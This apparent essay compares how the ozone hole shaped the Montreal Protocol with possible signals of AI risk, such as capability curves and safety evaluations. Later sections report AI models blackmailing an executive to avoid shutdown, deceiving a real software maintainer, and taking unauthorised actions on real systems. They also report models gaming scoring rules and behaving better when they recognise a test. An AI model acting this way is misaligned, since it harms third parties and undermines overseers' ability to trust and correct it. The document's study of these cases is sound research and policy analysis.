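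Governments sought stricter controls after November 1985. By December 1986 the Americans had moved from seeking limits on spray cans to seeking the elimination of almost all CFCs, and their largest producers had accepted some form of international control. The notes to Haas's article cite a May 1987 report in *Nature* that West Germany was working towards eliminating CFCs by 2000. These changes fit the claim that the hole mattered and are harder to explain if it made no difference.

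They also fit other explanations. Watson recalled that CFC emissions had been flat in the early 1980s only because of a recession, and rose sharply once it ended. This mattered because the models ran for a hundred years and small differences in growth compound:

- Growth of 1.2% a year: 1.012¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.3 times the starting emissions
- Growth of 2.5% a year: 1.025¹⁰⁰ ≈ 12 times the starting emissions

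According to Haas, projected health effects were 90% greater with the faster growth. A return to growth could therefore make the forecasts much more worrying even without news from Antarctica. The new assessment, the two workshops and the EPA's court deadline all fell in the same period, so timing alone cannot show which of them changed the American position.

DuPont is a useful test because the accounts disagree about it. In *The role of expertise*, Grundmann argues that the damage observed in the ozone hole convinced the company, which signalled in 1986 that it would no longer oppose international controls. Yet in March 1988 its chairman still told senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. The wish for equal rules better explains DuPont's behaviour in 1986, since a company can want its competitors regulated without believing that its product caused the hole. Grevsmühl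 and Briday themselves note that even the biggest American companies opposed a binding treaty until the last months of negotiation. These companies may have accepted controls in principle while resisting any particular cut.

### Coverage and government positions

If publicity drove policy, countries with more coverage should have acted first. In *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, Grundmann (2002) found two reports on the subject in the German press in the weeks before the treaty, and eight in the *New York Times* alone. He links the heavier American coverage to the active American policy.

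The other countries don't fit this pattern well. Canada and the Nordic governments had pressed for controls since 1983, before there was a map of the hole to print. West Germany was more willing to accept deep cuts than Britain or France, despite its thin newspaper coverage. French television showed NASA's animation in 1986, but France remained one of the main opponents of controls within the EC. Counts of a few articles over a few weeks are a crude measure of coverage, but the cost of controls predicts these positions better. Canada, Norway and Sweden had already restricted CFCs in spray cans, while Britain and France were large producers and exporters of CFCs. West Germany is an exception here too, because it had a major producer, Hoechst.

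Coverage may also have resulted from policy. Winfried Lang, an Austrian diplomat who took part in the negotiations, wrote that the American delegation stayed in constant contact with the media to raise public expectations, so that reluctant delegations, mainly those from the EC, would accept substantial cuts. Lang left open whether this worked or whether the EC changed its mind for its own reasons.

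The publicity had some effect, at least in Britain. Grundmann quotes Benedick's account of American environmentalists who campaigned there and, from early 1987, obtained television interviews, press articles and questions in Parliament. In April the British government asked the State Department to restrain them, which it would hardly have done if the campaign had been ineffective. The request is some of the best evidence that public pressure reached a reluctant government, and it came in the same month that a British delegate helped to draft the chairman's text. But the campaigners attacked British policy in general, so the episode does not show how much the maps contributed.

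### What delegates said during the talks

The records from 1986 and 1987 mostly support Benedick. At the first session a UNEP official mentioned the hole in his opening speech, but the delegates argued about chemicals and dates. Haas cites a scientific meeting that UNEP held in 1987 to compare different models' forecasts under various CFC controls. Delegates needed such forecasts to choose between percentage cuts. Modellers could calculate the ozone loss under a 20% or 50% cut, but not yet what it would take to close the hole.

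The treaty's terms also suggest that the images had little effect on it. CFCs would have kept accumulating under a 50% cut, so the treaty would not have ended the hole. Negotiators could not have known how much chlorine was too much, but they clearly did not base the figures they chose on Antarctic data.

Official papers are less useful for finding out what worried people. If delegates had agreed to leave the ozone hole out of their arguments, the record would look much the same whether or not the hole privately alarmed them. The historians' case therefore depends heavily on interviews, which is a weakness but probably an unavoidable one.

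### Four possible effects

**Setting the agenda.** There is strong evidence that the Vienna conference of March 1985, not the hole, put a CFC protocol on the diplomatic agenda. The hole may have had more effect on the public agenda. According to Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*, Mario Molina recalled that public action was far from certain in the mid-1980s until the hole emerged. Press and television attention rose afterwards, although American consumers had already acted once, in 1975, without a hole to prompt them.

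**Speeding the talks.** Governments set a 1987 target date for the treaty before the hole was discovered, and they met it, so the hole did not bring the treaty forward, but it may have prevented a delay. At the end of the first session, the EC, Japan and the Soviet Union all wanted to postpone the next one, and a sense of urgency would have helped those who refused. The evidence for this effect is weak, because the American court deadline also encouraged speed and no one has shown that the hole was decisive.

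**Deepening the cuts** is the most plausible effect of the images on the 1987 treaty, though the evidence is circumstantial. The forecasts alone gave strong support for a freeze and a 20% cut. When a senator asked Watson for his opinion some time after the Vienna conference, he suggested at least a freeze and a cut of about 20%. The further 30% had much less support. It added little to the benefits that the White House economists had calculated, and it divided Reagan's advisers. Fear of another surprise like the hole was a good reason to want a larger margin of safety. The EPA had a separate reason to want a deeper cut, since only a cut of 50% or more would bring substitutes to market.

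**Winning ratification and later tightening.** US ratification probably needed little help from the images. The Senate had already voted overwhelmingly for a strong agreement, and it approved the treaty unanimously. The evidence is strong that the hole mattered to the later tightening, once scientists had shown its cause. The EC, the main opponent of deep cuts in 1987, agreed in March 1989 to eliminate CFCs. *The ozone story*, an article in a Penn State research archive, claims that the stalemate over CFCs ended only after the discovery of the hole and irrefutable evidence. This fairly describes the move from a 50% cut to a phase-out, but it is wrong about the 1987 treaty, which came before the proof.

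The images did less to establish that the ozone hole was man-made than the measurements of chlorine monoxide and the findings of the Ozone Trends Panel, which no map of total ozone could replace. They probably helped the public accept that conclusion, which some newspapers had reached early. On 6 September 1987, ten days before the decisive flight over Antarctica, the London *Observer* ran the headline "Cancer-Causing Hole in the Sky Is Man-Made".

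### A world without the hole

Gavin Schmidt, writing for RealClimate (2017), thinks that if Farman's group had never published, NASA, the South Pole group or Japanese researchers would soon have reported the loss, with similar effects on the negotiations. NASA showed its map three months after Farman's paper, so the delay might have been no longer than that.

If scientists had published the same data without maps, the expeditions to McMurdo and Punta Arenas would probably still have gone ahead, because the Halley graphs already showed a loss that chemists needed to explain. The proof of what caused the loss, and so the case for a phase-out, would have been much the same. Watson would have had less to show European politicians, and television would have had little to broadcast. That might have made the talks harder, but there is no good way to tell by how much.

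Had the hole never formed, more would have been different, but many of the conditions that favoured a treaty would have remained. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* lists the hole's visibility as one of several, along with the fear of skin cancer and the small number of producers (DuPont alone made a quarter of the world's CFCs). Governments would also have had the Vienna resolution, the 1985 assessment and the American threat of trade measures. They would probably have agreed a protocol in 1987 or soon afterwards, with a freeze, a cut of about 20% and regular reviews. A 50% cut would have been possible but less likely.

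The difference between those cuts was substantial. Take again a gas of which the atmosphere holds 20 years' worth of emissions and loses 0.2 of a year's worth annually. If every country made the same cut, the gas would at first increase each year by:

- Freeze: (1 − 0.2) ÷ 20 = 4%
- 20% cut: (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ 20 = 3%
- 50% cut: (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 20 = 1.5%

The weaker treaty would have let the gas build up twice as fast as under the treaty that governments signed. How long that lasted would have depended on the reviews. Rowland and Harris could still have found the small ozone loss over the Northern Hemisphere in the ground records, but without the flights through the Antarctic vortex, it would have been much harder to attribute that loss to CFCs. A company in DuPont's position could have kept asking for proof well into the 1990s.

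## Whether AI risk lacks a comparable visible signal

Warnings about advanced AI resemble the 1974 warning about CFCs in that the worst harm they describe has not happened, so nobody can map it. Some people who give these warnings hope for a "warning shot", an event short of catastrophe that would do for AI what they believe the ozone hole did for CFCs. Whether AI risk lacks such a signal depends on what made the ozone hole convincing, and the images were only part of that.

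### Seven tests from the ozone case

| Test | How the ozone hole met it |
|---|---|
| It measures the world, not a forecast | Instruments recorded how much ozone was overhead |
| It has a baseline | Halley's October readings had stayed near 300 DU for most of two decades |
| Independent observers confirm it | A ground station and a satellite found the same loss by different methods |
| A layperson can read it | The polar map showed a patch that looked like a hole |
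| It connects to personal harm | Less ozone lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer |
| Its cause is testable | Rival explanations implied different amounts of chlorine monoxide and other gases |
| It recurs | The hole came back every spring |

Because the ozone hole returned each year, NASA's team could check its doubtful readings a year later, and aircraft in 1987 could record the air before and after the loss. After a one-off accident, investigators have only the records people happened to keep.

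The ozone hole did not meet every criterion when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Scientists could test its cause but did not yet have the results, and the link to cancer rested on projections. An AI signal could therefore fall somewhat short of the criteria and still be useful. A missing baseline would be harder to make up for. Ozone measurements at Halley began in the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs, and nobody could have collected those early data in 1985.

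### Published comparisons between ozone and AI

Susan Solomon, who led the 1986 expedition to McMurdo, attributes the success on ozone to the problem being personal, perceptible and practical. She applied these three criteria to global warming in MIT's *Rising to the climate challenge with Susan Solomon* (2024). The hosts of the podcast Your Undivided Attention asked her about AI in *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), from the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology.

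Solomon called the problem personal because of cancer, which people fear even when the odds are low. It was perceptible because measurements showed Antarctic ozone falling by half, and practical because users of CFCs could switch to alternatives. Some makers of simple electronics could clean their parts with lemon juice and water instead of a CFC solvent. None of the seven tests corresponds to practicality, because it is a property of the remedy rather than the signal.

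She was doubtful about AI, though she said she was no expert on it. In her view, companies change when the public demands it, and AI companies stand to make enormous profits. The technology is also so new that people have little to compare it with. When a host talked about breaking the belief that AI's course is inevitable, she answered that fear of AI reflects values that other people may not share.

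The hosts suggested that AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, might make AI risk more personal, as losses over the populated north had done for ozone depletion. But the same chemicals caused the northern losses and the Antarctic hole, whereas harm to a lonely user is poor evidence about whether a much more capable system would escape human control.

The Center for Humane Technology's *From Ozone to AI* comes close to claiming that whenever a crisis has Solomon's three qualities, people act and institutions follow. Solomon herself describes the process as less automatic, and doubts that anything would have happened on ozone if Americans had not already given up spray cans. The Center's notes to the episode also say that all 198 members of the United Nations signed in Montreal, when only 24 countries and the European Community signed that day. The error matters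 for AI because it suggests that a treaty needs everyone's agreement from the start.

*Governing the unprecedented*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, compares AI with both ozone and climate change. It argues that climate change became politically unavoidable only once its harms were visible, and that AI is advancing too fast for governments to wait as they did on climate. The essay says governments acted quickly on ozone once scientists accepted the evidence, but they signed the Montreal Protocol six months before the Ozone Trends Panel reported its conclusions.

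Other comparisons start from disasters and ask which of them led to international agreements. Five conditions seem to help:

- An institution already exists that can bring governments together and draft a text.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' interests roughly align.
- A remedy is available.

The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released little radiation, and the United States could respond by changing its own rules, so no treaty followed. In 1986, fallout from Chernobyl spread across Europe, and governments agreed on two conventions within five months. They could work through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had members in both Cold War blocs and staff who could draft treaties. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan, perhaps partly because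 those conventions already existed.

These conditions come from a handful of famous cases, so they are a rough guide at best. They still show a limit of the seven tests. A signal can show a clear cause and harm that crosses borders, but it cannot provide an institution, a remedy or a shared interest. The ozone case had all three, although people often overstate how ready the remedy was. Solomon calls it an "urban myth" that the companies had substitutes waiting, and DuPont estimated that substitutes would take five to six years.

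### The view that AI risk is too abstract

One explanation for the lack of an AI treaty is that the danger is still too theoretical to motivate anyone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest official account of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments may therefore lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

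The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and from the use of AI to attack computer systems. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, the evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Their most relevant example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. They judged that AI systems in 2025 were not capable of this but were improving in relevant skills.

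The case for AI risk resembles, in outline, the case for ozone depletion in 1984, when there was a plausible mechanism, measurements supporting some parts of it and no observed ozone loss. But the ozone mechanism was much better established. Chemists could measure reaction rates in the laboratory and put them into a model of the stratosphere. Nobody has comparable measurements from which to calculate how an AI system more capable than any existing one will behave.

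Polls in the United States regularly find more people worried than excited about AI, which suggests that abstraction is not keeping people there from worrying. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers public support for limits on AI development plausible in the United States and Britain but notes that most countries have little data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of researchers' common ground, cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. Polls also make worry look firmer than it is. Someone who reports being worried about AI may be thinking of jobs rather than catastrophe, and the answer does not show what that person would give up to reduce the risk.

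Even so, the polls are evidence against the simple version of the argument. Americans became worried about AI without a map, just as they turned against spray cans without one in 1975. But a worried shopper in 1975 could buy a roll-on deodorant instead, and the fall in sales put pressure on manufacturers. Someone who worries about an AI system escaping control has no equivalent choice, because giving up a chatbot does little to slow the development of the next model.

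AI risk does lack a comparable signal in a narrower sense. Experts disagree about how large the worst dangers are and how soon they might arrive, and no measurement has yet settled the disagreement. This matters more to officials who must justify a costly rule than it does to the public. In 1987 Donald Hodel could tell Reagan's Cabinet to wait until the scientists agreed, but by the end of March 1988 that argument was much harder to make.

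### The view that signals exist and the means to act are missing

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) blame governments' failure on the politics and economics of AI rather than a lack of foresight. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from a treaty that binds them. China will not accept inspectors who need access to confidential training methods and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Countries such as Britain are counting on AI for growth, and many poorer countries depend on American or Chinese technology and care most about getting access to it.

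International AI institutions exist but are weak. The international safety report and the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI now serve as shared scientific assessments, as the 1985 ozone assessment did for CFCs. The bodies that produce them do not negotiate limits, and governments have not set a target date for a binding agreement on AI, although they set one for CFCs at Vienna.

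Substitutes are a harder problem for AI than they were for CFCs. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold. The obvious alternatives to a very capable AI system are a less capable one or a more tightly restricted one, and both give up some of what the buyer wanted. AI companies often say there is no other workable way to build the technology. One of the podcast's hosts replied that they have no reason to look for one until somebody pressures them, and Solomon agreed. CFC makers behaved in much the same way, but there was never much doubt that chemical substitutes existed, whereas nobody knows whether an AI system can be both as capable as its makers want and reliably safe.

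There is some political will. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of a new model to trusted partners while officials assessed it, and had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. Both actions concerned what particular models could do, and the government could take them without consulting anyone abroad. The closest ozone parallel is the American aerosol ban of 1978, which also did not apply to producers in other countries.

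If this view is right, better evidence alone should change little. The chemicals known as PFAS offer some support. Scientists can measure their build-up in water, soil and crops, and people call them "forever chemicals". Yet they have far more applications than CFCs had, and an expert whom GESDA interviewed says their makers lack incentives to find replacements.

In the ozone case, however, the European Community went from resisting deep cuts in CFCs to accepting their elimination between 1987 and 1989, even though it had the same large producers throughout. Proof of what caused the ozone hole arrived in between, although the treaty had also changed the producers' prospects by then. Evidence can change a government's position when institutions and remedies are available, so the two explanations for inaction on AI are less opposed than they look.

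Wilkinson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis, which would itself be a signal, and want governments to prepare by drafting treaties in advance. Chatham House gives an example from the ozone treaty's later history. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses, do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. An American-led amendment to phase them down was ready years before governments adopted one at Kigali in 2016. The treaty's origins, however, weaken the claim that lasting agreements rarely come from foresight alone, because governments had agreed to negotiate on CFCs before anyone announced the hole.

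### The view that weak evidence calls for restraint

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw a different conclusion from the lack of evidence. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they call it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most mental work, because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the precautionary principle and advise policymakers not to act on speculative estimates. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, reasoned similarly when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and asked for rules based on empirical evidence.

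The argument about calibration is stronger for AI than it was for CFCs. The ozone forecasts also kept changing, but chemists could name the reactions responsible. Two people who give different odds of an AI catastrophe often cannot identify a measurement that would bring their estimates closer.

Unreliable estimates of AI risk do not show that the danger is small, and a government that treats the risk as zero because of them is also making an estimate. The ozone models left out reactions on cloud particles, so their forecast of ozone loss over Antarctica was far too low. Not knowing the mechanism could as easily have made the forecast too high, and nobody knows whether estimates of AI risk are too high or too low.

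Casper and colleagues reply that existing evidence is a skewed sample of the risks, partly because developers choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users after its launch in 2023, and the company never published an account of the decisions that led to this. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. In addition, a record of safe operation is weak evidence about a failure that has not occurred before. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

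The paper's remedy depends on distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Process regulation can produce evidence, so a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt it rather than a reason to delay. The paper lists 15 goals for such policies and finds that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do more to pursue them.

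The paper also asks readers to guess which quotations come from the AI debate and which from defenders of tobacco or fossil fuels. The quotations are uncomfortably similar, but this cannot show that the AI sceptics are wrong. CFC manufacturers used the same language, and some of their doubts in the 1970s were reasonable.

The two sides disagree less about policy than their rhetoric suggests. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), one of the articles the critics attack, asks for strong evidence before "highly committal" policies, but a duty to report incidents commits a government to very little. The article recommends incident reporting and monitoring, though the critics complain that it gives regulators no definite part in either. Casper and Kapoor both helped write the 2026 international safety report, and Narayanan advised on it. The two sides still disagree mainly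 about whether governments should compel companies to produce evidence, and what governments should do if that evidence never becomes conclusive.

Casper and colleagues have the better case on compulsion, as the ozone history shows. Anyone with a Dobson instrument could measure atmospheric ozone, so the British Antarctic Survey did not need permission from CFC manufacturers such as DuPont. AI companies, however, own both their systems and the records of how those systems behave, so independent researchers cannot build a baseline unless the companies cooperate or the law requires them to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise asks policymakers for reporting rules that generate evidence, and China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce such rules.

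### How the two problems differ

| | CFCs in 1987 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | About a dozen companies | Few leading developers, but many people can run copies of published models |
| Uses | Mainly sprays, cooling, foams and solvents | Almost any work done on a computer |
| Rivalry | Companies wanted equal rules for competitors | The United States and China each want to lead |
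| Harm | More ultraviolet light at the ground | Several dangers with different causes |
| Common unit | Tonnes weighted by ozone-depleting potential | None agreed |

AI most closely resembles CFCs in how few producers it has. Building a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and American and Chinese developers produced almost nine in ten of the notable models of 2024. A few governments could therefore reach most of the industry, as they could with CFCs. The similarity ends when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it cannot recall them and users can run the model without any monitoring. Solomon thinks the first question about any mistake is how hard it would be to undo. CFC emissions are hard to undo because the chemicals last for decades, but closing a factory at least stops it from adding more, whereas a published model can keep spreading after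 its developer has shut down.

CFCs and advanced AI also differ in their uses. "Nobody worried about having to use a different hairspray," the political scientist Matthew Paterson told GESDA. A limit on advanced AI would affect medicine, programming, research and warfare all at once, and each of these uses has its own defenders.

Rivalry between states may be the most serious difference between the ozone and AI cases. American CFC producers disliked being the only ones under strict rules, and a treaty resolved this by binding their competitors too. Equal rules on AI would deny a strategic lead to governments that want one. Unequal rules are no easier to agree on. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a freeze at existing levels would favor one side.

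AI risk also has no single harm to measure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) groups the dangers by cause. In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance to develop a biological weapon. In misalignment, the system pursues something its makers did not intend. Systemic risks, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power, can arise even if every system works properly and nobody means any harm. The categories overlap, and many of the more than 1,600 risks in one catalogue fit none of them neatly.

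The effects of ozone depletion, including skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage, all followed from the amount of ozone overhead, so one map could represent the whole problem. No single quantity links AI risks such as engineered pandemics and mass unemployment. Evidence that AI helps criminals break into computers shows a real danger, but it reveals little about whether AI systems would resist human control.

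This complicates treaties as well as public understanding. Finke asks when governments that had agreed to limit AI could safely relax the limits. They would first have to agree on why they had imposed them, and some might have been worried about runaway systems, others about unemployment or military rivalry. One proposal is to cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model. Like a limit on tonnes of CFC, such a cap controls an input that inspectors can count. But better algorithms and data let developers get more from the same computing power, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 does not become more destructive over time.

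Companies with money at stake would work to satisfy whatever measure of AI risk governments chose, whether or not the danger had passed. They could, for example, train a model to do well on a safety test without making it safer. CFC makers could dispute the ozone readings from the Halley research station, but they had no similar way to improve them.

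## What could serve as a visible signal of AI risk

Six kinds of evidence could partly do for AI what the ozone measurements did for CFCs: capability curves, staged demonstrations of misalignment, real incidents, published rates of misbehaviour, satellite images of data centres, and discoveries that affect security. Each passes some but not all of the seven tests drawn from the ozone case. Evidence that passes more tests has not drawn a stronger official response. Governments reacted fastest to a discovery whose details almost nobody outside two companies and a few agencies has seen.

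### Capability curves

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known curve. It tracks the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success (p) to the time a person needs (t):

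p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The curve gives a horizon for any success rate. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours, because 1 ÷ (1 + 3/12) = 0.8. The hours are how long the task takes a person, and the model may need much less time.

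Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's figures as of October 2026, puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Since 2023 the horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. Over a year, that works out as:

- Central estimate: 2^(365/129) ≈ 7 times
- Slow end: 2^(365/158) ≈ 5 times
- Fast end: 2^(365/104) ≈ 11 times

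METR had first reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and lowered the figure after finding a mistake in its curve fitting. At this rate of growth, the correction amounts to about five weeks of progress. A trend this steep can remain detectable despite errors that would have hidden the change of 1% a decade that ozone modellers were looking for.

A bigger problem is that the tasks are becoming too easy for the latest models. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it acknowledged that the new set still had relatively few tasks that these models failed (METR, 2026). A curve fitted mostly to successes gives a poor estimate of where failure begins. NASA's software had a similar problem in 1983, when Antarctic ozone fell below the thinnest of its standard profiles. The longest tasks are also the hardest to score. On tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the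 apparent successes illegitimate because the model had satisfied the scoring rule without properly doing the work.

The record also has gaps. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure some models late or not at all because its capacity is limited. Metavert's table has no figure for any leading model newer than Opus 4.6, so the public curve ends well before the models people were using by the end of 2026.

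The time horizon has strengths as a signal because its baseline goes back to models from 2019 and most people can understand a task that would take someone a day and a half. But it measures ability rather than harm. Businesses want a longer horizon in a coding assistant, and the same rise would appear whether or not the model was obedient. The curve also has no link to personal injury comparable to the one between thin ozone and skin cancer.

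Such a curve is also hard to turn into a rule. Josephine Schwab, a researcher on AI governance, argues that the Montreal Protocol worked because scientists gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators. Schwab suggests making capability benchmarks legally binding, with METR's tests as a foundation, but concedes that the pace of development makes them hard to set. The treaty, however, set its limits in tonnes of chemicals, and ozone readings did not trigger its cuts.

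Companies already set their own thresholds, but these can be difficult to apply even with good access to the evidence. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. When the US government intervened over particular models in 2026, it was concerned about their hacking ability, which is much easier to connect to a victim than a time horizon is.

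### Staged demonstrations of misalignment

In 2025 Anthropic tested how Claude Opus 4 would behave as an assistant in an invented company. The model had access to emails suggesting that it would soon be shut down, and to evidence that an executive was having an affair. In one run it threatened to reveal the affair. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail attempts and similar misconduct in up to 96% of the tests, most often when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. Other companies' models showed similar patterns. Anthropic called this agentic misalignment because it arises in models that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions.

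The story is useful in briefings because anyone can follow it without knowing how a language model works. CeSIA, a French think tank that works on AI safety, has used the study in most of its presentations to policymakers. This doesn't show that the study has affected policy, since a minister can find an example memorable without changing a policy because of it.

The main objection is that the scenarios are contrived. Researchers wrote the emails, invented the secret and created the conflict. The 96% rate was measured under conditions designed to produce misconduct, so it does not show how often a model in an ordinary office would do anything similar. Like the laboratory chemistry behind the 1974 warning, a staged test shows what is possible but not its scale in the real world.

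Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a different test design in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested four models for sabotage of research and confirmed no cases. Their result and Anthropic's could both be right, because a model might blackmail an executive in one setting and do honest research in another. The contrast shows how much the headline number depends on the scenario chosen.

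Demonstrations also become less informative once they are well known. Anthropic traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in its own survival, and says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. That would be a real improvement, but the test became famous, and newer models have probably been trained on descriptions of it. A good result on the old scenario could mean that the model has changed or that the scenario was in its training data.

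Researchers can respond by building new scenarios. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic described models altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person acting on their behalf. The researchers wanted "concrete anchor points" for dangers that otherwise sound abstract, so that other people could measure the same failures. Such scenarios would make the cause easier to test, because an experimenter can change one detail and run the scenario again. They are less useful for establishing a baseline, because if each year's demonstration uses a different story, nobody can tell whether models are getting better or worse.

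### Incidents outside the simulation

During a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, AI agents committed misconduct that nobody had staged. The institute was measuring how well seven models could solve a security exercise on a simulated network, and had deliberately given them access to the open internet and switched off some of the usual safety filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* reports 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to tamper with a public software project and deceive its maintainer. A human reviewer refused the change, and investigators found no real-world harm.

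The runs divide as follows:

- Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs, or 21%
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 runs, or 3%
- The other five models together: 0 of 44 runs

These are small numbers. If a model misbehaved in 5% of runs, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing no misbehavior in 44 runs (0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.10), and the 44 runs here were split among five models.

The institute asked readers to interpret the incident with caution. Its own choices had made the behaviour possible, and errors in the instructions had left some runs with no permitted solution. But agents also broke the limits in some runs that had a permitted solution, so the errors don't fully explain the behaviour. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. Critics of the blackmail study could point out that its scenario was scripted, but the maintainer in this incident was a real person who had nothing to do with the test.

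Unlike most accidents, an AI incident leaves a full transcript, and researchers can restart the model from a chosen point with altered information. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, did this to find out whether Mythos 5 had mistaken a real maintainer for part of the exercise. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the test, and simulated the responses so that nothing reached the internet. Mythos 5 continued its attack in every sample they observed. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

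When the researchers separately asked the model about the same situation, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where they gave this answer. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't explain the attacks, and asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing its behavior.

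**Models that recognise tests** make it harder to interpret an encouraging result from the same investigation, in which newer Anthropic models attacked much less. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, but the institute cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation. Järviniemi and Souly's group think recognition may partly explain the improvement in one newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of some results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the comparison.

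A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that two models both misbehave in 20% of runs when they show no sign of recognising a test and in 2% when they do. The older model recognises 10% of tests and the newer one 80%:

- Older model: (0.9 × 20%) + (0.1 × 2%) = 18.2%
- Newer model: (0.2 × 20%) + (0.8 × 2%) = 5.6%

The measured rate falls by more than two-thirds, although neither model is safer when it believes the situation is real. To detect this, testers have to report separate rates for when the model recognises the test and when it believes the situation is real, and even then they depend on the model's written reasoning to tell the two apart. Ozone scientists had many problems with their instruments, but measuring the ozone layer did not change how it behaved.

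Models tend to hold back when they expect an examiner to judge their conduct, but may act with less restraint if they decide their victims are fictional. Mythos 5 often described its targets as simulated, for reasons the researchers considered invalid, and then carried on. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. This advice is sensible because a model can also mistake real use for a simulation.

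That summer Anthropic also disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). In October the company added that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use, but it called the impact minimal.

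The count of such incidents depends heavily on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. The search missed a set of records, and staff discovered a fourth incident only while collecting transcripts to share with METR. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using a first filter to pick out 9.2 million (about 2%) for Claude to review. The review found nothing else as serious. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow in scope and unlikely in ordinary use. These conclusions come from the company's assessment of its own models, based on its own records and with Claude as the reviewer.

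A rise in reported incidents could come from worse AI behaviour, more testing or better search methods. We can't tell which, because few organisations were looking for incidents a few years ago and so there is no baseline. The UK institute is now auditing its past evaluations, which may recover part of that baseline.

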